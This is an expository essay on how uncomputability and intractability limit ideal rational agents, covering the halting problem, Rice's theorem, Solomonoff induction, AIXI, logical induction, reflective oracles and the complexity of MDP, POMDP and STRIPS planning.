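# What uncomputability and intractability imply for the design of rational and ethical agents

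## Computable, tractable and ideal: the notions needed

Computability theory is the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a machine can solve given unlimited time and memory. Computational complexity theory studies how much time and memory the solvable problems require. Logicians developed computability theory in the 1930s to settle a question about proof. Computer scientists developed complexity theory in the 1960s, when digital computers had made it useful to know which scheduling and routing problems a machine could solve on a large scale. Neither group was thinking much about agents, but their theorems apply directly to an agent that follows the standard account of rational choice, because such an agent has a great deal to calculate.

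### The ideal agent

The standard account is a definition. An *expected-utility maximiser* is an agent that always takes the action with the highest probability-weighted value. Write $U(o)$ for the utility of an outcome $o$, a number that measures how good the outcome is, and $P(o \mid a)$ for the probability of that outcome if the agent takes action $a$. The maximiser then takes

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o),$$

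that is, the action for which the sum is largest. Suppose a doctor has two drugs. One brings an improvement worth 50 with probability 0.9 and otherwise does nothing, which comes to 45. The other brings a recovery worth 100 with probability 0.5 and otherwise does nothing, which comes to 50. A maximiser prescribes the second.

The formula defines the best action, but it gives no procedure for finding that action and doesn't account for the time and memory the search takes. This hardly matters with two drugs and two outcomes. In larger problems, the available actions are long plans, the outcomes are whole courses of events, and the probabilities also have to be obtained, so a designer can write down the definition and still have no program that satisfies it.

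### A question that no program answers

A program is a finite list of instructions. In Alan Turing's 1936 model, a machine with a finite number of internal states reads one square of a tape at a time. Its current state and the symbol on the square determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. Turing put no limit on the length of the tape or on the running time (*Turing Machines*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A problem is *computable* if some program always stops with the right answer, even if that program would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. Calling a problem computable is therefore a rather weak claim, whereas calling it *uncomputable* means that no program can solve it even with unlimited time and memory.

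A program is a piece of text, so one program can be another's input. Turing used this to construct a *universal machine*, a fixed machine that reads the description of any other machine, together with that machine's input, and carries out the same steps. An ordinary computer is a universal machine, except that its memory is finite. The Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, is the claim that Turing machines can compute anything that a rule-governed method can compute. Nobody can strictly prove it, because "rule-governed method" is an informal notion. But no counterexample has been found, and several quite different formalisms turned out to compute exactly the same functions as Turing machines.

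It would be useful to know in advance whether a program will stop or run forever. In his letter *An impossible program*, Strachey (1965) described it as folklore among programmers that no program can tell this for every other program. He had never seen a proof in print, though Turing had once given him one verbally.

The halting problem is *undecidable*, meaning that no single program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program halts on that input. To prove this, suppose such a program H exists and always correctly outputs "halts" or "runs forever". Then it is easy to write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to determine whether that program halts when given its own text as input. If H outputs "halts", D loops forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops. When D is run on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts,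 so H is wrong about D. The same construction works for any candidate for H, so no correct one exists.

The halting theorem rules out a single method that decides, for every program and input, whether the program halts. A checker can still recognise that a great many programs halt, such as one that prints one word and stops. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), a paper on whether people could keep a very capable AI system under control, notes in its definitions that the theorem does not make every program's halting unpredictable. The theorem also does not apply to a single program with a single input, because the answer is either yes or no, and so one of two trivial programs ("print yes" and "print no") is already right.

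Some quantities and answers that are not computable are still *limit computable*, meaning that a program's successive guesses converge on them, though one may never know how close the current guess is. Whether a given program halts is an example. We can run the program, guess "runs forever" for as long as it keeps going, and change the guess to "halts" if it stops. The guess changes at most once and settles on the right answer, but while it is "runs forever", an observer can never know that it is final.

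### Rice's theorem, exactly

Rice's theorem extends the undecidability of halting to every non-trivial property of the functions that programs compute. A property is non-trivial if some computable functions have it and others lack it. Each program computes a function from inputs to outputs, which is undefined for any input on which the program never stops. The Open Logic Project's *Rice’s Theorem* states that, for any set C of such functions, if some program can decide for every program whether the function it computes belongs to C, then C is either empty or contains all the computable functions.

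The proof is a *reduction*, a translation of one problem into another that shows the second is at least as hard as the first. Suppose a checker could decide some non-trivial property. We assume that the function with no outputs lacks the property (if it has it, we use the opposite property instead), and we pick a program G that has it. To find out whether some program X halts on its own text, we write a new program that runs X on that text, discards the result, and then runs G on its input. If X halts, the new program computes what G computes, so it has the property. If X never halts, the new program never outputs anything, so it lacks the property. We could therefore use the checker to decide whether X halts, which no program can do in general.

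Some properties of a program's text, by contrast, are decidable. The Open Logic Project's examples include whether the program has more than 22 lines and whether it contains a "while" statement. Whether the program ever outputs an even number is undecidable, because that depends only on the function it computes. Whether it stops within a thousand steps is decidable, because we can run it for a thousand steps and check. That question isn't about the function alone, since two programs can compute the same function at different speeds.

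Alfonseca and colleagues state Rice's theorem as covering any non-trivial property of a Turing machine. Read literally, this is false, because the number of states is a non-trivial property and anyone can count them. This common mistake matters because the loose version would seem to rule out all useful inspection of programs. The exact version rules out a general test of unrestricted input-output behaviour. It does not rule out tests of a program's text, tests of its behaviour up to a time limit, or proofs about programs written in a restricted form.

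### Methods that exist and take too long

Even a decidable problem can be out of reach because solving it would take too long. A customer at a salad bar with 30 ingredients wants the best possible salad. If the tastes added up, the customer could find it in 30 checks, by trying each ingredient once and taking the pleasant ones. But ingredients interact. Pineapple and dried tomato may each be delicious but horrible together. If no combination's taste can be predicted from the others, the customer can be certain of finding the best only by trying all $2^{30}-1 = 1{,}073{,}741{,}823$ of them. At one a second, that takes about 34 years.

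A faster taster helps little. Someone who could judge a billion salads a second would finish 30 ingredients in about a second and 50 in 13 days. Sixty would take 37 years, and 90 would take about 39 billion years. Each added ingredient doubles the work, so a taster twice as fast could handle only one more ingredient in the same time. Work that doubles in this way grows *exponentially*. Work grows *polynomially* if it never exceeds a constant multiple of some fixed power of the input's size $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. By convention, a problem is *tractable* if a polynomial-time method solves it and *intractable* otherwise.

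The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* points out that, under this convention, a method that takes $n^{1000}$ steps counts as feasible and one that takes $2^{0.000001n}$ steps does not, although the second is far quicker on any input people are likely to have. Computer scientists keep the convention because it classifies problems the same way on every ordinary model of a computer, and because the problems people can solve on a large scale have mostly turned out to have polynomial methods with small exponents.

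The salad bar problem is hopeless because the tastes follow no pattern, so any combination left untried might be the best. Most problems of interest do have a pattern, described by a short list of rules or constraints, and a clever method might use it to avoid trying every combination. Complexity theorists sort such problems into classes.

**P** is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. **NP** is the class in which every "yes" answer has a proof of reasonable length that a program can check in polynomial time, however hard the proof is to find. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, which may be hard to assemble but is easy to check once assembled. A standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of logical conditions, such as the constraints on a conference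 timetable, can all be met at once. **PSPACE** is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. It includes everything in NP, because a program can try the candidate proofs one after another and reuse the same memory each time. Many problems about winning strategies are in PSPACE, since a winning strategy has to work against every possible reply.

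Here a reduction must also run in polynomial time. A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it in this way, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. *PSPACE-complete* is defined the same way for PSPACE. In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved that SAT is NP-complete. A fast method for SAT would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP, including the travelling salesman problem of deciding whether a tour of given cities fits within a given distance.

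Does such a method exist? Nearly all specialists believe not, and nobody has proved it. The classes form a chain,

$$\text{P} \subseteq \text{NP} \subseteq \text{PSPACE} \subseteq \text{EXP},$$

where **EXP** is the class of problems solvable in exponential time. By a descendant of Turing's argument about halting, mathematicians have proved that P and EXP differ. At least one of the three steps must therefore be a real one, but for none of them has anyone shown that it is. That P differs from NP is a conjecture, and so is the claim that P differs from PSPACE, though the second is the safer bet: if P equalled PSPACE it would have to equal NP as well, and the converse does not follow. So "this problem is NP-hard, therefore intractable" always carries a silent "if P differs from NP". Undecidability results carry no such condition.

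These classifications also concern the *worst case*. Complexity theorists measure a method by the longest time it takes on any input of a given size, so a hardness theorem shows that every correct method is slow on some inputs. It does not show how common those inputs are or whether they arise in practice. SAT is again the standard example, since programs quickly solve large families of practically interesting instances. A method may also gain speed by giving up exactness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simple, fast method for the NP-complete problem of finding the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. The method's answer is never more than twice the optimal size.

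### No method, or no fast method

If a problem is uncomputable, no method solves it, even on a better computer. A designer can at best solve a restricted version or use guesses that converge on the answer, with no way to tell when they have reached it. If a problem is intractable, the only methods that solve it are slow, so a better computer helps a little, and special structure or a tolerance for error may help a lot. Perfect prediction is uncomputable, which is why nobody can exactly program AIXI, an ideal agent that depends on it. Optimal planning can be intractable even in a small world whose rules the agent fully knows.

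The first limit does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite. A deterministic machine with finite memory and no outside input must eventually stop or repeat an earlier configuration, and once it repeats one it will loop forever. In principle, an observer with enough memory can therefore always decide whether it halts. But 300 bits of memory already allow $2^{300}$ configurations, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so deciding whether a real machine halts can still take far too long to be practical.

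These limits raise three questions for anyone designing an agent. How much do they rule out for one agent in one environment, given that the theorems are about all programs or the hardest inputs? If the agent must fall short of the ideal, what makes one way of falling short better than another, when nobody can compute the ideal to measure the distance? And how do the limits affect ethics and values? A moral theory that requires the best consequences sets much the same maximisation problem, with moral value in place of $U$, so it matters whether the theory is meant as an account of what makes acts right or as a method for choosing them. Whoever gives an AI system its values faces the practical version of this problem, since a limited machine has to act on those values and limited people have to check that it does.

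## Why perfect prediction cannot be computed

The formula for the ideal agent contains a probability for each outcome, which an agent in an unfamiliar world has to learn from experience. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff published a general method for doing this, called *Solomonoff induction*. It takes every program that could have produced the data so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and bases its prediction on what they would output next. The method learns very quickly, but no program can carry it out.

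### Every program at once

Imagine a universal machine $U$ whose program comes from tossing a coin, one toss per bit. Solomonoff's prior $M(x)$ is the probability that the output of such a machine begins with the data $x$:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,x \sqsubseteq U(p)} 2^{-|p|}.$$

Here $|p|$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, and $x \sqsubseteq U(p)$ means that the output of $p$ begins with $x$. A 10-bit program gets weight $2^{-10}$ because that is the probability that coin tosses spell it out. The predicted probability that a 1 follows $x$ is $M(x1)/M(x)$.

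Suppose the data are 010101 and only two programs fit them. One is 10 bits long and prints alternating 0s and 1s forever. The other is 20 bits long and prints 010101 followed by endless 1s. The first has 1,024 times the weight of the second, so the next bit is 0 with probability 1,024/1,025. In reality infinitely many programs fit any data, but they are weighted in the same way.

This works so well when the source involves no chance because the number of mistakes is limited. Suppose a program of $k$ bits generates the sequence, and we always bet on the more probable next bit. Whenever we lose a bet, the programs that predicted the actual bit held at most half the weight, so $M(x)$ falls by at least half. But $M(x)$ can never fall below $2^{-k}$, because the true program always fits. We therefore lose at most $k$ bets. If the true program is 125 characters of eight bits each, then $k$ is 1,000,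 and we make at most 1,000 mistakes in an infinite sequence.

For sources that involve chance, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, cite a bound of $E + O(\sqrt{E})$ on the errors Solomonoff induction makes, where $E$ is the number made by a predictor that knows the true source. Someone who knows that a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time will always bet on heads and lose about 3,000 bets in 10,000. The square root of 3,000 is about 55, so Solomonoff induction makes at most about 3,000 errors plus some multiple of 55, and the multiple depends on how complex the source is. The bound assumes only that the source is computable, which is a weak assumption because it allows any process that a program could simulate, including dice rolls.

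### A bad sequence for every predictor

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument that no computable method of prediction can succeed on every computable sequence. He was criticising Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a logic of induction. The argument has the same form as the proof that the halting problem is undecidable, in which a program does the opposite of what a supposed halting-checker predicts.

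Take any computable predictor and build a sequence one bit at a time. Run the predictor on the bits so far. If it predicts that the next bit is 1 with probability above one half, write 0, and otherwise write 1. Then repeat with the longer string.

Laplace's rule of succession is a good example of a predictor that the construction defeats. After $n$ bits, $k$ of them 1s, the rule assigns probability $(k+1)/(n+2)$ to the next bit being 1.

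| Bits so far | Probability of a 1 | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 |

The pattern in the sequence 10101… is obvious, but Laplace's rule never assigns the correct next bit a probability above one half, however long the sequence continues.

Adding code that detects alternation doesn't solve the problem, because the repaired predictor is also a program and the construction yields a bad sequence for it too, though a less obvious one. A program also can't close the gap by combining all computable predictors. It would need a list of exactly those programs that always produce a prediction, and no program can generate that list. Solomonoff's formula avoids the need for a list by summing over all programs, but this makes it uncomputable because some of them run forever without printing another bit.

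In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) apply the construction to $M$ itself. If a program could compute $M$'s predictions, the bad sequence for $M$ would also be computable. Some program of $k$ bits would then generate the sequence, so $M$ would assign any opening stretch of it a probability of at least $2^{-k}$. But $M$ gives each successive bit of the sequence a probability of at most one half, so the probability of the first $t$ bits is at most $2^{-t}$. This same halving limits Solomonoff induction to a few mistakes. Once $t$ exceeds $k$, the two bounds contradict each other, so no program can compute $M$'s predictions.

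We can infer little from the theorem about how often such sequences occur. The general method for constructing them requires the source to run the predictor and invert its output. Weather and planets don't do this, although another agent might.

### Strong predictors are long programs

No program can predict everything, and Legg (2006) proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that a short, elegant one can't even predict everything simple. He measured the complexity of a sequence or predictor by the length in bits of the shortest program for it, and he counted a predictor as learning a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. He showed that any predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$ must itself have complexity of at least $n$, give or take a constant.

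A program can generate the bad sequence of a predictor $p$ by running $p$ and flipping each prediction. This program needs only $p$ and a fixed amount of extra code, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than $p$. Since $p$ fails on this sequence, it cannot predict every sequence up to a complexity much above its own.

Legg also built a predictor that comes close to this limit. Its extra length stores one number, the count of programs of up to $n$ bits that print forever. With this count, the predictor can run all programs of up to $n$ bits in parallel until that many have printed enough bits, and then ignore the rest. No general method can compute the count, because that would amount to solving the halting problem. The complexity that the theorem requires is therefore largely information about which programs print forever.

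Legg then proved a stronger result. For every $n$ above some threshold, which he puts at around 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and machine, no consistent formal system can prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$. If such a proof existed, a short program could find it by searching through all proofs, then output the predictor. That program needs only about $\log n$ bits plus a constant, so the predictor would be far simpler than the first theorem allows. Legg concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental, and he extends this conclusion to agents that learn from reward.

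I think this conclusion needs a large qualification, which Legg's own paper supplies. The sequences that only complex predictors can learn are extremely slow to compute. One short, fixed program learns every sequence whose $n$th bit takes fewer than $2^n$ steps to generate. Given $n$ bits of data, it runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps each and uses the first one that fits the data to predict the next bit. A simple predictor therefore exists for any world whose processes are even moderately quick to simulate, but it is very slow, needing about $6 \times 10^{60}$ steps for 100 bits of data. Legg accepts that a realistic theory would have to restrict both the sources and the predictors.

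### Degrees of uncomputability

Some uncomputable quantities are easier to approximate than others. To approximate $M(x)$, we can run all programs in parallel and add $2^{-|p|}$ when a program $p$ has printed $x$. The total approaches $M(x)$ from below, though nobody can tell how much is still to be added. The probability of the next bit is a ratio of two such totals, so its estimates may rise and fall, but they converge, which makes the probability limit computable. Leike and Hutter show that if we remove from $M$ all programs that print only finitely many bits, the result is not even limit computable for some universal machines.

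AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, extends Solomonoff induction from prediction to action. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are environments $\nu$, programs that take in actions and return observations and rewards, and it mixes them with weights $w_\nu$ that favour the simple ones:

$$\xi(e \,\|\, a) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu(e \,\|\, a),$$

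where $a$ is a series of actions and $e$ the series of observations and rewards that follows. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected future reward under $\xi$, with later rewards discounted so that the total is finite.

The proof that AIXI is uncomputable uses an adversarial environment instead of an adversarial sequence. This environment gives no reward as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and gives full reward forever after the first deviation. If AIXI were computable, the environment would be too, so it would have some positive weight $w$ in the mixture. An agent following AIXI's policy there would receive no reward, and its expected reward would fall towards zero and eventually below $w$. But deviating would have an expected reward of at least $w$, so an agent that maximises expected reward would deviate, which contradicts the assumption that it follows AIXI's policy.

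Leike and Hutter go further and show that AIXI, as Hutter defined it, isn't even limit computable. They give two reasons.

Ties are one difficulty. If two actions have exactly the same value, either will do. But an agent that always takes the best action, and breaks ties by a fixed rule, would still have to determine whether the two values are equal. A program that has only converging estimates of the values can never confirm that they are, because estimates that agree to a million digits may differ in the next.

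The other reason is how the original definition assigns value to an infinite future. In some of AIXI's hypotheses, the environment stops responding at some point, as if the world had ended, and the definition counts rewards only in histories that continue forever. Suppose one action brings a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another brings a reward of 0.01 and then the world continues forever with no further reward. The definition gives the first action a value of zero, so the agent picks the second. This result is odd, and the definition also requires the agent to work out which histories never end.

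Both problems can be fixed. An agent that accepts any action within some margin $\varepsilon$ of the best no longer has to detect ties. If rewards count as they arrive, whether or not the world later ends, the value estimates can only rise as the agent looks further ahead, which makes the value limit computable. With both changes, Leike and Hutter obtain a limit computable agent that is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal, and the margin can shrink towards zero over time. Their lower bounds are less general than their headline suggests. They prove that the original agent is not limit computable for particular choices of universal machine, but for an arbitrary one they prove only that it is not computable.

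Much less is uncomputable if the agent already knows its environment. If the environment and the discounting are both computable, and the environment never stops responding, then an $\varepsilon$-optimal agent is computable, because rewards far enough in the future hardly count. For example, if each step's reward counts 1 percent less than the previous one's, everything after step 528 makes up less than half a percent of the total, so an agent with a 1 percent margin of error can ignore later steps. It then has a finite tree to search, although with two actions and two possible responses per step the tree has about $10^{318}$ branches. The problem becomes uncomputable when the agent doesn't know which environment it is in and treats every program as a possible one.

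### Does an ideal have to be limit computable?

Leike and Hutter hold that an ideal agent must be limit computable to be useful as a guide to practical research. They reason that we can stop a limit-computable method at any time and use its current answer, which will be close to the correct one if the method has run long enough.

If a function is limit computable but not computable, no program can calculate, for every input and margin of error, how long to run the approximation. If one could, we could run the approximation for that long and read off the answer, which would make the function computable. Better mathematics therefore cannot supply the missing rate of convergence. The definition of limit computability also allows a program to print nonsense for its first $10^{100}$ steps before it begins to converge, so limit computability is not enough to make an ideal useful.

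It doesn't seem necessary either. The original AIXI fails the test, yet Leike and Hutter themselves mention that it had inspired some impressive applications. Legg describes the minimum description length principle, a practical method that favours the shortest encoding of the data, as a computable approximation to Solomonoff induction. Such methods work by considering a narrower range of hypotheses, rather than by running the full limiting process and hoping that the result is close to the limit.

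I'd still keep the test for a more modest purpose: if an ideal fails it, that is a reason to check whether the ideal is badly stated. The search for a limit-computable agent led Leike and Hutter to a better definition of value, under which the agent no longer gives up a reward of 1 for a reward of 0.01.

### What a computable predictor can be guaranteed

Putnam's argument rules out a program that matches every computable predictor, but not one that matches every predictor with a limited running time. A program can list these time-limited predictors by attaching a clock to each program and stopping it when its time is up. A predictor that combines them runs more slowly than the ones it matches.

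*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses this to address *logical uncertainty*, the uncertainty of a reasoner that has not had time to work out what follows from what it already knows. Someone who knows exactly which program a computer runs may be unsure of its output because they haven't seen the input, which they can resolve by observation. But if they are unsure because the program computes a distant digit of pi and they haven't done the calculation, their uncertainty is logical, and they can resolve it by thinking.

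Standard probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about mathematical facts. It requires that if $A$ implies $B$, then $B$ is at least as probable as $A$. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Real reasoners aren't that sure until they compute the digit, and they need some standard for the probabilities they use before then.

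Garrabrant and colleagues propose a market in the sentences of a formal language. A share in a sentence is worth \$1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner's probability for the sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell a share. Each day, traders see the prices and place orders, while a slow process proves theorems. A trader *exploits* the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount, where "possible" means consistent with the theorems proved so far. A computable series of prices is a *logical inductor* if no trader that computes its orders for day $n$ in time polynomial in $n$ can exploit it.

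Suppose that on day $n$ traders can buy and sell shares that pay \$1 if the sentence "digit number $10^n$ of pi is a 7" is true. No known method would let a trader compute that digit in the time available. If the price stays at 15 cents, a trader can sell a share each time. After a thousand sales it has taken in \$150, and if a tenth of the digits are 7s, it owes about \$100. It can continue with limited risk by keeping its stakes small and waiting for the theorem-prover to settle old shares before it sells more. If the price stays at 5 cents, a trader can profit by buying instead. So the price has to approach 10 cents, assuming that 7s make up a tenth of these digits and that no fast method finds a pattern in them. Nobody has proved either assumption. If there is a fast method, some trader uses it and profits until the prices reflect the pattern.

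A trader exploits the market only if its possible losses stay limited. A trader that buys 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000 may profit on every round, but its possible losses grow without limit, so it doesn't qualify.

Putnam's trick returns when a sentence refers to its own price. One such sentence is true exactly if its price is below 50 cents. Below that price it pays \$1, so everyone should buy, and at 50 cents or more it is worthless, so everyone should sell. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would leave the market without a stable price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices, as they would if traders could see prices only to a limited precision. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another then always does neither at some price in between.

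The logical induction algorithm pools all the permitted traders, each with a budget and a small weight, and every day finds prices at which the pool gains almost nothing. It goes through every pairing of a program with a polynomial and stops the program when the polynomial's time limit runs out, so it never has to decide which programs run in polynomial time.

The prices converge in the long run, because if a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) also states that the final prices give every string of observations at least a constant fraction of the probability that $M$ gives it. In that sense, a computable process converges on something at least as good as Solomonoff's prior.

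Garrabrant and colleagues give no definite running time, because it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists its traders, and they call their account impractical. They also prove that no program can compute a deadline by which the price of every provable sentence will have come close to \$1. If a program could compute such a deadline, it could also determine whether any given sentence is provable, which no program can do in general. It would search for a proof while checking for a price that is still too low after the deadline. One of these searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles below \$1.

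The guarantees concern only the long run, so a logical inductor would still be one if its first billion days of prices were replaced with arbitrary numbers. A program can satisfy the criterion, which shows that good reasoning by a limited reasoner is a consistent and achievable goal. But the criterion guarantees nothing about the price of a particular sentence on a particular day, and an agent that has to act that day needs such a guarantee.

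Logical induction also leaves open how to act on the prices. Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer address this in their theory of bounded inductive rationality. Their agent faces a series of decisions, and each of its hypotheses recommends options and predicts their rewards. Roughly, a rational agent tests every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follows those that deliver the high rewards they predict. Such an agent learns to value a bet on hard-to-predict digits of pi at its average payoff. The standard applies to an agent's record over an endless series of decisions, so it too guarantees little about the next one.

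### Agents that predict one another

A source that runs the predictor and does the opposite is unlikely to occur in nature, but an opponent in a game would ordinarily try to do this. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose each player is a program that simulates the other to find the best reply. Player 1 then simulates player 2 simulating player 1, and so on, so neither ever makes a move.

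Players who learn from experience avoid this regress but face another problem. A Bayesian player can learn to predict its opponents if it initially gives their actual strategies positive probability. For every player to learn this way, the class of strategies they consider must include the best replies to beliefs about that class. Game theorists call the problem of finding such a class the *grain of truth* problem.

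Some small classes of strategies contain a best reply to any belief about an opponent from the same class. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, this is true of the class of all strategies of the form "cooperate until round $t$ or until someone defects, and defect from then on". This is much harder to achieve with large classes. AIXI considers only environments that a program can simulate, and no program can simulate AIXI, so its hypotheses exclude any world that contains a second AIXI. In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved that in some games, rational players who are unsure of each other's payoffs cannot learn to predict each other.

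*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends a 2016 conference paper and presents a general solution. Every player has access to a *reflective oracle*, an imagined device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that use the oracle. A program can query the oracle about whether the probability that some program produces a given output is above or below $p$. The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability is exactly $p$, in which case it may answer at random.

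The diagonal argument fails against an oracle that may answer at random when two outputs are equally likely. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether it is more likely to output A or B and then outputs the less likely one. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers A or B with equal probability, the program outputs each half the time, so neither is more likely and a random answer is allowed.

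Using a reflective oracle, Wyeth and colleagues construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and also the best replies to reasonable beliefs about the class. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, so the strategies can be limit computable too. In any computable game with any number of players, players using these strategies reach a point where each is almost certainly within $\varepsilon$ of its best reply to the others, even if they did not know the game at the start. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies reflective oracles, and a new variant of them, to agents that also predict their own future actions. These agents face the grain of truth problem too, because each agent's own policy has to be among the policies it considers.

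In matching pennies, the only equilibrium has both players choosing at random with equal chances, so a player who has learned to predict the opponent perfectly has learned to give heads a probability of one half. That prediction is correct but gives the player no advantage. The convergence also has no usable rate, which is true of every limit-computable method that isn't computable. Finally, all the players have to consult the same oracle. When a game has several equilibria, the oracle in effect determines which one they all play, so the players already agree on much that real opponents would first have to settle.

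## Why optimal planning is intractable

Choosing actions can take far too long even for an agent that knows every probability and reward in its world, and so doesn't face the prediction problem that makes AIXI uncomputable. Planning is harder when information is hidden, when there are other agents, or when there is no deadline. The difficulty also depends on how the world is described to the planner.

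### Everything in view

The simplest model of planning under uncertainty is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. The planner receives a list of states, a list of actions and two tables. One table gives the probability that an action in a given state leads to each possible next state, and the other gives the reward for that action in that state. The agent always sees its current state. A *policy* assigns an action to every state at every step, and the planning problem is to decide whether some policy has an expected total reward of at least $K$ over $T$ steps.

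With 10 states, 3 actions and 5 steps, a policy has 50 entries, so there are $3^{50}$ policies, or about $7 \times 10^{23}$. But a planner can find the best one by working backwards. At the last step, the best action in each state is the one with the highest immediate reward. The planner uses those values to find the best action in each state at the fourth step, then the third, and so on. It evaluates 3 actions for each of the 50 entries, or 150 evaluations in all.

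In 1987 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that this problem is P-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that can be solved in polynomial time, so using many processors in parallel most likely can't solve it much faster. The same is true if the process runs forever and the planner discounts or averages the rewards. A long horizon therefore adds little difficulty as long as the agent can see the state.

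The method's running time is polynomial in the number of states, but that number may be enormous. A building with 50 doors, each open or shut, has $2^{50}$ states, about $10^{15}$. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 2013) argues that MDPs can be solved efficiently in theory, but that large ones still require better practical algorithms.

### Short descriptions of large worlds

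It is much easier to describe that building by listing its 50 doors and how each action changes them than by listing its $10^{15}$ states. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, studied planning with such descriptions in the simplest setting, where the agent knows everything and actions never fail. The world is described by a list of conditions, each true or false. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. Bylander proved that deciding whether any sequence of actions leads from a given starting state to a given set of goals is PSPACE-complete, even if no action has more than two preconditions and two postconditions.

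Optimal planning is intractable partly because the shortest plan can be exponentially long. For example, suppose an agent faces a row of 30 lights, all off, and has one action for each light. The action turns its light on and turns off every light to the right, but the agent can take it only if that light is off and every light to the right is on. Exactly one action is then possible at each stage, and the lights count upwards in binary. Turning them all on takes 1,073,741,823 actions.

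A planner still needs little memory to find out whether a plan exists. To look for a plan of up to a billion steps, it tries every state as a halfway point and checks each half separately, splitting again until it reaches single steps. Because it reuses the same memory for both halves, it stores only about 30 states at once, though the search may take astronomically long. The problem is therefore in PSPACE. To show that it is among the hardest in that class, Bylander translates any machine with a polynomial amount of memory into a planning problem. Each condition records a fact about the machine, such as "square 7 contains a 1", and each action carries out one possible move. A plan exists exactly when the machine would output "yes", so a fast planner could be used to solve every problem in PSPACE quickly.

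Bylander also found that only severe restrictions make the problem easier. If actions can only make conditions true, no plan needs more steps than there are conditions, but the problem is still NP-complete. It can be solved in polynomial time if actions have no preconditions, or if each action changes a single condition and requires only that certain conditions be true. A slightly modified version of rearranging stacks of toy blocks meets the second restriction. An agent can always put every block on the table and then build the new stacks from the bottom up, which takes at most two moves per block, but finding the shortest rearrangement is NP-hard.

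When each action has one precondition and one postcondition, planning is NP-hard, but its exact complexity class is still unclear. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) examines this case. Planning is harder when actions can have several outcomes and the plan has to succeed whichever occurs. Planning from short descriptions is then EXP-complete, even when the agent can observe the full state. Since P and EXP are known to differ, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it.

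### Hidden state

A doctor usually sees symptoms and test results and has to infer the disease. A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) models this by adding to an MDP a list of possible observations and the probability of each in every state. The agent sees only the observations, so a policy now assigns an action to every possible history of observations.

Suppose an agent chooses one of 3 actions at each step and then receives one of 2 possible observations. A plan for 5 steps is a tree with one choice at the first step, two at the second (one for each observation), then four, eight and sixteen. That makes 31 choices with 3 options each, so there are $3^{31}$ plans, about $6 \times 10^{14}$. A computer that checked a billion plans a second would finish in about a week. For 10 steps, the tree has 1,023 choices, so there are $3^{1023}$ plans, about $10^{488}$.

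These counts don't prove that the problem is hard, because a method might skip most of the plans, as working backwards does for an MDP. A planner can skip nearly all of them here too. The agent's best way to continue depends only on what it has done and seen so far, not on what it would have done after seeing something else, so the planner can find the best continuation for each history of actions and observations separately.

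| Steps | Choices in one plan | Possible plans | Histories to evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | about $6 \times 10^{14}$ | 1,555 |
| 10 | 1,023 | about $10^{488}$ | about 12 million |
| 30 | about 1 billion | a number with 512 million digits | about $4 \times 10^{22}$ |

An ordinary computer can easily handle 12 million histories, but each further step multiplies the number by six. At a billion histories a second, 30 steps would take over a million years. A reduction gives strong evidence that no cleverer method could avoid this growth, whereas counting plans or histories can't settle the question.

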